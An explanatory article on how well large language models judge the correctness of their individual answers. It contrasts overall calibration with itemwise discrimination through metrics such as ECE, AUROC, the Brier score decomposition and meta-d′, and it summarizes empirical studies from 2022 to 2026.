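# How well language models judge their individual answers, and how easily those judgements change

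## Overall confidence and the judgement of single answers

A large language model is a program that continues a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. When the prompt contains a question, the continuation usually contains an answer, and a wrong answer tends to read as smoothly as a right one. So people also ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. Anyone who has the right answers can score this self-assessment much as meteorologists score a forecast of a 70% chance of rain.

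Suppose a model gives 80% confidence on each of a thousand questions and gets 800 of them right. Its confidence accurately reflects how often it errs, but doesn't help a reader choose which answers to check, because it is the same for the 200 wrong answers as for the right ones. *Overall calibration* is the agreement between confidence and the share of correct answers over a set of questions. *Itemwise discrimination* is the degree to which confidence is higher on a model's correct answers than on its wrong ones. Psychologists make the same distinction in people, and *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) applies their vocabulary to language models. In that vocabulary, metacognition is the monitoring of one's own thinking, and it can be well or badly calibrated and more or less sensitive, where "sensitive" means discriminating.

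Studies conflict on whether language models can recognise the limits of their knowledge. Steyvers and Peters attribute part of the disagreement to the methods for measuring confidence, which vary widely.

### Ways of obtaining a self-assessment

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to ask the model for it. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) used a prompt that asked for an answer and the model's confidence in it, defined as how likely the answer was to be true. Papers usually call the result "verbalized confidence". *Stated confidence* is a shorter name for any probability, rating or yes/no verdict that a model gives in words about its own answer.

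Studies use different scales for a model's judgement of its answers. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had models rate themselves from 1 to 10. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried both percentages and a list of phrases from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". To check the calibration of the phrases, they converted them to numbers in two ways. One used the probabilities that 123 people in a social-media survey assigned to each phrase, and the other used the model's own accuracy, on a separate batch of questions, when it used that phrase. A yes/no verdict has only two levels, but *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) gets a graded score from it by asking a model the same yes/no question 20 times, with some randomness in the sampling, and calculating the share of yeses.

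Researchers with access to a model's probabilities don't need to ask it the same question repeatedly. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed the model a question with a proposed answer and offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". They then read off the probability that the model assigned to "(A)", which they called P(True). This number is graded even when the model would print the same letter every time.

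Whereas P(True) concerns a verdict on the answer, *token confidence* is a score computed from the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer's own tokens. For a multiple-choice question, the score may just be the probability of the letter "B". Free text is harder to score because the same claim can be worded in many ways. In an example from Kadavath and colleagues, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability between them although they name the same man. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, make this their main objection to token probabilities. When a claim has many paraphrases, each wording may be improbable even if the claim itself is nearly certain.

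Many commercial models return only text, so researchers cannot see the probabilities. They can instead ask the same question several times and use the share of replies that match the original answer as the confidence. Four matches in five give a confidence of 80%. Tian and colleagues estimated their models' "conditional probabilities" this way, with ten samples per question, so the figures under that name in their paper measure agreement among samples.

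It matters whether the model rates a single option or distributes its confidence over all of them. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked for a probability for every option of a multiple-choice question and rescaled any set that did not add up to 1. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that when models rated four mutually exclusive options one at a time, the ratings added up to more than 100% on average under every method tested (P(True), percentages and verbal categories), and to about 300% in some conditions.

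The other detail is whether the model is asked for its confidence before or after it answers. *LLM Microscope* (2025) gives prompts for both. The first asks the model to rate its ability to produce the correct answer as a whole number from 0 to 100, without answering. In the second version, the model answers first and is asked for the number in a second turn, so it has an answer to go on as well as the question. The distinction is less clear for models that reason at length before they reply, since they can solve a short problem in their hidden reasoning before they report their confidence. For that reason Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, set the reasoning allowance of such models to zero when they asked about single-step tasks.

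All these requests concern one answer at a time. One could also ask a model how many of a hundred questions it will get right, or did get right. Its answer is an *overall estimate*, which carries no information about any particular question. This is different from the mean of a hundred separate confidences. For instance, the "predicted success rate" that Barkan and colleagues report on 1,140 Python programming tasks is a mean of the estimates for single tasks. The two figures need not agree, since a respondent can claim 90% confidence on each question and still expect about 70 correct answers from the hundred.

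### Calibration error and AUROC

Lin and colleagues give the strict definition of calibration. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of p, a share p of the answers it gives with confidence p is correct.

A cruder check compares only the averages. Michael and colleagues define overconfidence as mean confidence minus accuracy. Across their six question sets, eleven models from several companies had an average confidence of 88% in their favoured answers and were right on 79%, so they were overconfident by 9 points. This measure can miss errors, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the truth. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean confidence was 53.4% and its mean score was 53.8%, a difference of only 0.4 points. When its answers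 were grouped by confidence, the average gap between confidence and score was 2.5 points.

That last figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Papers differ in how they choose the bins and average the gaps, so their ECE values are only roughly comparable. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Michael and colleagues used ten intervals of equal width and a separate bin for answers with exactly 100% confidence. Tian and colleagues describe an average of squared gaps.

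The usual measure of itemwise discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the share of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer received more confidence, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means that every correct answer received more confidence than every wrong one. Steyvers and Peters report an AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on a multiple-choice test where its confidence exceeded its accuracy.

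AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged. It can therefore be used with scores that aren't probabilities, such as the 1-to-10 ratings of Bhattacharyya and colleagues, but it doesn't detect exaggerated confidence if the order is preserved. A given AUROC may also be easier to reach on one task than on another, which is why the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) also describes metacognitive efficiency, which measures discrimination relative to what performance on the task would allow.

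### Three models and a hundred questions

Suppose three models each answer a hundred questions and get 70 right. Model A gives 70% confidence every time. Model B gives 99% on each right answer and 90% on each wrong one. Model C gives 90% on fifty questions and gets 45 of them right, and it gives 50% on the other fifty and gets 25 right.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
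| Mean confidence | 70% | 96.3% | 70% |
| ECE, one bin per stated value | 0 | 0.277 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.243 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.243 | 0.17 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding errors because every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Model B overstates its success by 26 points, but anyone who knew that it gives 99% to right answers and 90% to wrong ones could pick out all 30 errors without a mistake. Its ECE also depends on the bins. Ten bins of equal width put 90% and 99% together, which lowers the ECE to 0.263. For Model C there are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 of them and ties in another 850. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 1,550 /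 2,100, or about 0.74.

The last four rows of the table concern the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Model A is off by 0.3 on 70 answers and by 0.7 on 30, which gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, although people often treat it as a measure of calibration alone. A formula that Murphy published in 1973 separates the two. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) notes that weather forecasters have used this formula for decades, while machine-learning researchers still tend to report only the total score.

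The algebra is short, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out in full. Let p be the confidence in a bin, q the share of its answers that are correct, w the share of all answers that fall in it, and ȳ the accuracy over the whole set. Within one bin the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Sum this over the bins, with the weights w. The leftover terms q(1 − q) add up to ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the weighted spread of the q's around ȳ, and so

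Brier = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The first sum, reliability, measures how far confidence is from accuracy in each bin, so despite its name, lower is better. The second sum, resolution, is larger when accuracy differs more between bins. It is subtracted, so it lowers the score. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the fraction of answers that were right, and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three models.

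This explains the odd ranking of Model A above Model B. Model B has the greatest possible resolution, 0.21, which cancels the uncertainty term completely. Its Brier score therefore equals its reliability term, and nearly all of that comes from the 30 wrong answers given 90% confidence: 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.243. Model A's resolution and reliability terms are both zero, so its score is 0.21, which is better by 0.033. A small change would reverse the order. If Model B had given its wrong answers 80% instead of 90%, its Brier score would have been 0.192 and it would have beaten Model A, while its AUROC would still have been 1.

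Model B's fault is also easier to repair. Testing it on questions with known answers shows that its "99%" answers are always right and its "90%" answers are always wrong. Replacing those labels with 100% and 0% reduces the Brier score to zero. Relabelling can't help Model A, because the model would still give every answer the same label. More generally, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* states as a proposition that resolution equals the variance of the confidences after recalibration, when every label has its correct value.

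Resolution ignores direction, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out. A model with 0% confidence on all its right answers and 100% on all its wrong ones still has maximal resolution, but its AUROC is 0. The formula is exact only if every answer in a bin has the same confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found discrepancies of 0.003 to 0.006 when it applied ten bins to stated confidences. These are small but not negligible compared with a gap like the one between A and B.

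### Why single answers matter

Whether Model B is worse than Model A depends on how someone uses their stated confidence. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four, and declining to answer scores zero. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 80%. If a user takes the stated confidence at face value and sets the threshold at 80%, Model A answers nothing and scores 0, Model B answers everything and loses 50 points, and Model C answers the fifty questions on which it gives 90% and scores 45 − 20 = 25 points. These results rank the models in the same order as their Brier scores. But if the user knows Model B's habits and sets the threshold at 95%, Model B answers only the 70 questions it gets right and scores 70, which neither Model A nor Model C could match at any threshold.

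Deciding when to abstain is thus the clearest use for a model's ability to tell which of its answers are likely to be right. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinical system, which should say when it does not know and pass the patient's file to a doctor. Barkan and colleagues tested such decisions by offering each model nine programming contracts in a row, chosen so that the model could fulfil half of them. Each accepted contract earned a dollar if the model succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. The model estimated its probability of success, accepted or declined, and saw the outcome of any contract it had accepted. Over 512 such sequences, the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high.

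Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024, learned to turn down about half the contracts, and its profits rose although its AUROC did not improve. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all of them and roughly broke even. Because half of the contracts were beyond Sonnet 3.5, declining at random would have left its expected profit at zero. It must already have had some ability to tell which contracts it could complete, and it used that ability when it became more selective.

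Routing works the same way, except that doubtful questions go to a stronger, more expensive model. Passing on 30 of the hundred questions would catch all 30 errors with Model B, but only nine on average with Model A, because the choice would be random. *Blind Spots* (2026) examines the idea on command-line tasks, where models estimated their chance of success from the task description before starting. On the easier of two benchmarks, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points and the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 38; on the harder benchmark, the figures were 15 and 41 points. *Blind Spots* concludes that the small models' estimates are unreliable for deciding where to direct effort. That may well be true, but a gap between averages can't establish it, since a router could subtract a constant 38 points. Routing would fail if the small model's confidence were no higher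 on the tasks it can do than on those it can't.

Human readers are worse placed than a router, because they rarely have a record of a model's past answers from which to learn what its confidence figures mean. To most people 90% and 99% both mean "safe", so they would not benefit from Model B's perfect discrimination. Readers also rely heavily on phrases such as "I'm not sure". Steyvers and Peters warn that models seem reluctant to produce such phrases, and that people without expertise in a subject are especially easily swayed by surface features of an answer, such as its length. Knowing a model's overall accuracy helps a reader decide how wary to be in general, but not whether to trust a particular answer.

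### The first experiments, 2022 to 2024

Work on stated confidence in language models began in earnest in 2022. The models from those years are long obsolete, but the experiments remain useful because they set the methods and their results already showed the gap between calibration and discrimination.

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, to attach a confidence to its answers to arithmetic problems. They labelled each training answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. If GPT-3 got 20% of some kind of multiplication right, every answer of that kind was labelled 20%, including the correct ones. They noted that 10 × 10 = 100 might get a low label because most products of two-digit numbers are hard for GPT-3. The model could learn from these labels how accurate it was on each type of problem, but not which individual answers were wrong.

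After training on about 10,000 additions and subtractions, the model was tested on new kinds of problem. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, better than the 0.374 for the probability of the answer's tokens. On multiplication and division, its stated confidence scored 0.155. Token probabilities did better there, at 0.104, and giving every question the same confidence, as Model A does, was slightly better, at 0.153.

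Two months later, Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. The models also judged their own free-form answers, and the answers they gave a P(True) above 50% were correct far more often than their answers overall. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved these judgements, mainly their calibration; the AUROC changed less.

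They also trained the models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". The training target for each question was the share of 30 sampled answers that were correct. A 52-billion-parameter model trained only on trivia questions reached an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic, with a Brier score of 0.194. When the training included arithmetic and other tasks, the AUROC rose to 0.987 and the Brier score fell to 0.042. The trivia-trained model therefore already ranked the arithmetic questions well, and much of its error was in the overall level of its probabilities. It resembled Model B, except that it was mostly underconfident on unfamiliar tasks.

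By 2023 the models in general use had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which shifts a model towards answers people prefer and tends to make its token probabilities less well calibrated. Tian and colleagues tested whether such models could give better calibrated confidence by stating it as a number, and found that they often could. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the calibration error was 0.140 when confidence was measured by agreement between sampled answers and 0.068 when the model stated a percentage. On the science questions of SciQ, using a stated percentage reduced the error only from 0.256 to 0.234, but asking the model for four guesses with a probability for each reduced it to 0.065.

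Discrimination did not improve along with calibration. Tian and colleagues measured it with the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of questions answered as the least confident answers are dropped. This area runs from 0 to 1 like AUROC, but it also rises with accuracy. On SciQ, it rose only from 0.752 to 0.763 while the calibration error fell by three quarters. For Claude 1 on TriviaQA, the calibration error improved from 0.074 to 0.049, but the area fell from 0.915 to 0.839. Some of that fall may reflect a loss of accuracy, since the agreement method picks the most common of ten answers. Tian and colleagues note in a footnote that a system which guesses at random between two options and always claims 50% confidence has a perfect ECE.

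Xiong and colleagues found a real example close to this. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it got 93.6% right and gave 100% confidence on every answer. Its ECE was excellent, at 0.064, but its confidence scores did not distinguish errors from correct answers. Across eight datasets with the plain prompt, GPT-4 had an average ECE of 0.180 and an average AUROC of 0.627. The older GPT-3 had averages of 0.520 and 0.513, and its AUROC was barely better than chance. Most of the stated confidences were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and the researchers suspect the models learned this habit from human writing.

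Sampling helped more than rewording did. Using five samples from GPT-3.5 instead of one stated confidence raised the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.548 to 0.927, and the average over five datasets from 0.564 to 0.730. On professional law it reached only 0.656. GPT-4's repeated samples were combined into a single confidence in three ways: counting agreement, weighting agreement by stated confidence, and fitting probabilities to the order in which the model listed its guesses. Over six datasets, the average ECE ranged from 0.069 to 0.148 depending on the method, while the average AUROC was 0.669, 0.669 and 0.676.

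## How well models tell their right answers from their wrong ones

### GPT-4 and people on the same questions

Many studies of stated confidence test only models, so it is hard to know what a good AUROC would be. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues, 2026) asked 87 Japanese-speaking volunteers 60 general-knowledge questions about Japan, and asked OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 the same questions in 87 separate runs. Twenty questions were yes/no, twenty had four options and twenty were open-ended, with some topics, such as Japan's largest lake, appearing in all three formats. The volunteers and GPT-4 gave a confidence from 0 to 100% with each answer.

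Averaged over the formats, GPT-4 got 84% of answers right and the volunteers got 66%. But GPT-4's mean confidence was 95%, 11 points above its accuracy, while the volunteers' mean confidence was 66%, the same as their accuracy.

The researchers correlated accuracy with confidence in two ways. When they averaged over respondents, so that each question was one data point, the correlation was 0.83 for people and 0.33 for GPT-4. When they averaged over questions, so that each person or run was one data point, it was 0.53 for people and 0.57 for GPT-4. At face value, GPT-4 was as good as people at judging how well it was doing overall, but much worse at judging which questions it got wrong.

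GPT-4's correlation of 0.57 may only reflect differences between question formats. The regression on these averages has 518 degrees of freedom (data points minus fitted parameters), which fits 261 points each for GPT-4 and the volunteers, or three per run and three per person, so each average seems to cover one format. GPT-4 did worst on open questions and was also least confident on them, and a difference like that between formats produces a correlation by itself. If accuracy and confidence were unrelated within each format, the published means and standard deviations would give a correlation of about 0.57 for GPT-4 and 0.26 for people. These figures are rough because the inputs are rounded, but GPT-4's whole correlation could come from its being slightly less confident on open questions. Format differences don't fully explain the volunteers' correlation, so those who knew more must also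 have been more confident.

A correlation also doesn't measure how high the confidence is. GPT-4's average confidence was still above 75% on a question it got wrong in every run.

GPT-4's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 for the volunteers. These figures are roughly the means across three question formats. GPT-4 scored 0.73 on yes/no questions, 0.40 on four-option questions and 0.78 on open questions, while the volunteers scored 0.70, 0.76 and 0.81. Without the four-option questions, both would average about 0.755. GPT-4's lower overall score therefore comes entirely from that format, where it was more confident in its wrong answers (99%) than in its right ones (96%).

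That figure is based on very few distinct errors. GPT-4 got 88% of the 20 four-option questions right, or two or three wrong per run. The number hardly varied between runs, so it was probably failing on the same questions each time. Repeating the questions 87 times gives a precise result for those 20, but not for four-option questions in general. One or two confident wrong answers, repeated in every run, would be enough to push the AUROC below 0.5.

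### Estimating the total score

Asking a model to estimate its overall performance is a more direct way to find out whether it knows how well it is doing. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) did this in five studies between late 2023 and early 2025, each comparing chatbots with 106 to 502 people. The chatbots and people predicted American football results and Oscar winners, guessed what hand-drawn sketches depicted, and answered trivia questions of the form "more or fewer than 75?", as well as similar questions about an unnamed university that nobody could look up.

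Everyone rated each answer and estimated their total score at the end. For the sketches and the two question games, they also predicted their total score beforehand, after a short practice round with feedback. The chatbots did the football task once a week for nine or ten weeks, the Oscars task 15 times, the sketches 30 times and the question games 100 times each. The table shows scores and estimates as percentages of all questions. The AUROC is for the ratings of single answers, pooled over runs.

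| Task | Model | Score | Estimate before | Estimate after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | ChatGPT-3.5 | 66 | – | 67 | 0.55 |
| Football | Bard | 57 | – | 66 | 0.60 |
| Oscars | ChatGPT-3.5 | 58 | – | 65 | 0.75 |
| Oscars | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 68 | – | 68 | 0.58 |
| Sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 63 | 66 | 80 | 0.76 |
| Sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5 | 50 | 72 | 0.74 |
| Trivia | ChatGPT-4o | 63 | 78 | 78 | 0.57 |
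| Trivia | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45 | 67 | 75 | 0.62 |
| Trivia | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 73 | 64 | 68 | 0.65 |
| Trivia | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 60 | 67 | 62 | 0.48 |
| University | ChatGPT-4o | 54 | 76 | 76 | 0.54 |
| University | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56 | 59 | 67 | 0.58 |
| University | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64 | 63 | 68 | 0.52 |
| University | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47 | 60 | 58 | 0.54 |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 is the clearest case of a model that estimated its total score well but judged its individual answers poorly. It predicted 18.9 right answers out of 30 and got 19.3, but its confidence ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern with the sketches. It predicted that it would recognise 10 of 20, recognised about one, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14, but it tended to be more confident in the few guesses that were right. Its AUROC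 of 0.74 is uncertain (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.85) because it depends on about 28 correct guesses out of 600.

Much of the accuracy of the good overall estimates may be luck. All fourteen estimates made after the task lie between 58% and 80%, although the scores range from 5% to 73%. A model that always estimated about two-thirds would look well calibrated whenever that happened to be its score. Whenever the estimate made after the task came within about five points of the score, the score was between 60% and 73%. ChatGPT-4o predicted 78% on the trivia and 76% on the university questions, while its score dropped from 63% to 54%. Claude Haiku 3.5 did adjust in the right direction, lowering its advance estimate from 67% to 60% as its score fell from 60% to 47%.

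If models monitored their own performance, their estimates of it should be more accurate after a task than before. On the sketches, people's average error fell from 2.95 to 2.36 drawings after the task, while ChatGPT-4's rose from 1.47 to 3.67 and Gemini's from 9.1 to 13.5. Cash and colleagues suspect that chatbots lack the cues people get from the experience of answering, such as how easily a word came to mind. But Haiku 3.5's estimates improved after the task in both of its studies, and Sonnet 3.5's improved on the trivia.

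Compared with people, the chatbots had smaller errors in their overall estimates in 13 of 24 comparisons and larger errors in seven. They were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones in ten of 28 comparisons, worse in four and about equal in the rest. Neither count shows that chatbots are particularly weak at judging single answers. But both counts are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Cash and colleagues acknowledge, a hundred conversations with one chatbot about the same 30 questions are not equivalent to a hundred people.

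People's own results differ widely between the two papers. The volunteers in Japan reached an AUROC of 0.76, and the Americans who played the trivia game only 0.50. The Americans got only 52% of the two-option trivia questions right, so they were mostly guessing, and people who are guessing can't tell their lucky guesses from their unlucky ones. This is a more likely explanation for the gap than Americans knowing themselves so much less well.

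### Separating self-knowledge from ability

Psychologists have a standard method for this problem. It comes from signal detection theory, which was developed to study how people pick out faint signals. Servajean and Servajean (2026) argue in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that researchers should use the method for language models wherever they can.

Suppose a model has to say whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. The theory assumes that each sentence gives the model some amount of evidence, which can be represented by a single number. Positive sentences give higher numbers on average, but the two groups form bell curves that overlap. The model answers "positive" whenever the number is above a threshold. Its ability at the task, called d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. To calculate it, let H be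 the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive and F the share of negative sentences that it wrongly calls positive. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. With H = 84% and F = 16%, z(H) is about 1 and z(F) is about −1, so d′ is 2.

Suppose the model uses the same evidence to rate its confidence. An error is unlikely when the number is far above or below the threshold, and much more likely when it is close. An ideal observer's confidence therefore depends on the distance from the threshold. With the threshold halfway between the peaks, an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 gets 69% of answers right, and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.66. At a d′ of 2 the figures are 84% and 0.80, and at 3 they are 93% and 0.90. The observer makes the best possible use of its evidence in all three cases, so the rise in AUROC is entirely due to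 greater ability at the task.

On a two-option task with 64% right answers, such as the university questions, an ideal observer would have an AUROC of about 0.62. Claude Sonnet 3.7's 0.52 is well short of that, but somewhat less bad than it would be if 0.8 were achievable.

To remove the effect of ability, researchers count how often the model gave each confidence rating to right and to wrong answers, then find the d′ that makes those counts most likely for an ideal observer. This value is called meta-d′. While fitting it, they keep the answering threshold in the same relative position as in the real task, so that a preference for one answer doesn't distort the result. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is the usual measure of metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the answers, and 0 means they reflect none of it.

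Servajean and Servajean measured this for OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium on three tasks. The models judged the tone of film-review sentences, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The first task had 20,000 trials per model and the others 10,000, so these figures rest on far more data than the 0.40 for GPT-4.

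| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Tone | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Tone | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
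| Missing "the" | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing "the" | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

DeepSeek's AUROC falls from 0.80 on the first task to 0.57 on the last, but its ratio barely changes. This means that the AUROC fell because DeepSeek had difficulty spotting a missing "the", rather than because it was worse at judging its own answers. The two measures can also give opposite rankings: DeepSeek judging tone has a higher AUROC than Mistral judging speech and writing (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77). When different models did the same task, the rankings mostly matched, because the models had similar ability at the task.

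All nine ratios are clearly below 1, so every model left some of its information unused. But the ratios are also well above 0, and GPT-5 used at least 83% of its information on each task. This strongly suggests that language models have some access to the quality of their individual answers, at least on two-way judgements like these.

A model can have a good ratio and still give ratings that are little help in finding errors. Mistral's ratings of its missing-"the" answers used about 70% of the available information, but there was so little of it that the AUROC was only 0.55. Mistral also used just two of the five confidence levels for nearly all of these answers, which creates ties that pull the AUROC towards 0.5. The ratio is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model could report its confidence better, but a user deciding which answers to check needs the AUROC.

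### Where the ratio breaks down

The theory behind meta-d′ makes strong assumptions, including a single dimension of evidence and bell curves of equal width. Servajean and Servajean note recent findings that the ratio is not fully independent of ability or of a general tendency towards high or low confidence. It can also exceed 1 when a respondent picks up further information between answering and rating. Estimating it takes many trials when a task is easy, because errors are rare, so Servajean and Servajean doubled the number of trials for judging tone.

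Open-ended questions are a bigger obstacle. "What is the largest lake in Japan?" doesn't give the model two possible stimuli to tell apart, so there is no d′ to divide by. Treating right and wrong answers as the two stimuli doesn't solve this, as Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, because d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of correctness against confidence. Their ratio is therefore close to 1 whatever the model does. The remaining variation in his data followed differences in the width of the two bell curves, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

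He uses a measure from information theory instead:

information ratio = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness).

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone sees the model's confidence, and I is how much seeing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. Of the three imaginary models that each got 70 of a hundred questions right, Model A scores 0 because its confidence never varied, Model B scores 1 because its confidence identified every error, and Model C scores about 0.17. The formula does not depend on how many options a question has.

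The information ratio does not replace meta-d′/d′, however. Dividing by H adjusts for the share of right answers but not for how much evidence the model had, so even an ideal observer would score well below 1 on a hard task. Like the resolution term of the Brier score, the ratio also ignores whether confidence is higher for right answers or for wrong ones. Yoshizawa and colleagues used a closely related measure, and GPT-4 got a positive score of 0.09 on the four-option questions even though it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers.

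Cacioli applied it to the token confidence of four small open models on factual questions, in 224,000 trials. Llama-3-8B-Base had the lowest accuracy on a set of trivia questions (48%) and the most informative confidence (0.30), while Gemma-2-9B had the highest accuracy (63%) and the least informative confidence (0.15). Discarding the less confident half of the answers raised Llama's accuracy by 26 points and Gemma's by 17. All four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology.

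Earlier versions of his paper reported that ranking the four models by accuracy gave exactly the opposite order to ranking them by how informative their confidence was. He has since withdrawn this claim, because the program that marked the answers often missed a correct answer inside a longer sentence. Compared with human markers, it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After he corrected this, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose by 13 points and its confidence went from the most informative of the four to the third. On a second question set, the two rankings were no longer related. A marking error of this kind directly affects measured discrimination, because it counts right answers that deserved high confidence as wrong.

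### Acting on doubt

To test whether models use their uncertainty when choosing an answer, Servajean and Servajean added a warning to the prompt that one of the two answers carried a high risk. In all three tasks, GPT-5 then required stronger evidence to give the risky answer. The other two models mostly shifted in the same direction, but less. Switching to the safer answer at random would have lowered d′, but d′ changed clearly in only four of the 27 comparisons between conditions. The answers that changed were therefore mostly borderline ones, which suggests that the models could to some extent identify which answers were borderline.

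In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) tested twenty models on a wider range of abilities. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released well after GPT-5. The battery has 524 questions in six areas: learning rules about invented words, judging one's own knowledge, reasoning about other people, attention, comparing magnitudes, and deciding in advance whether to ask for help. In the first five areas, the model answers a question and then chooses whether to keep or withdraw the answer. The measure is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn.

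For a verdict with two levels, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half this difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average difference, 39 points, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.70. GPT-5.4's 28 points correspond to 0.64, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's −1 point to 0.5. Five models, four of them Gemini models, kept about 95% or more of their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were correct.

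Accuracy did not reliably predict how well a model told its right answers from its wrong ones. Zhipu's GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy but ninth for choosing which answers to withdraw, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth and second on the same measures. Larger models were not consistently better either. On the questions about the model's own knowledge, the difference shrank from 30 to 11 points as the Qwen models got larger, grew from 17 to 28 points across the three sizes of GPT-5.4, and stayed at 17 or 18 points for the Gemma models.

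Some of these rankings depend on only a few answers. Sonnet 4.6 scored 93 points on comparing magnitudes, but it got 98% of the 88 questions right, so that score depends on about two errors. Without that area, its average would fall from 39 to 26 points. Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors in that area, so the difference cannot be calculated. Each model also took the battery only once.

A model may also keep every answer even though it can tell which ones are doubtful. If wrong answers aren't penalized, a model that is right 97% of the time has no reason to withdraw any. Rarely asking for help is ambiguous in the same way. In the sixth area, a right answer earned full credit, an answer given with a hint earned half, and declining earned a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 answered 99% of the questions without help, which Cacioli interprets as monitoring without regulation. But it earned 91% of the possible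 credit. A few well-chosen requests for hints would have raised its score, but frequent requests would have lowered it.

The results from six trick questions about the invented words are harder to explain away. Seventeen of the twenty models got all six wrong, kept every answer and offered to bet on each one.

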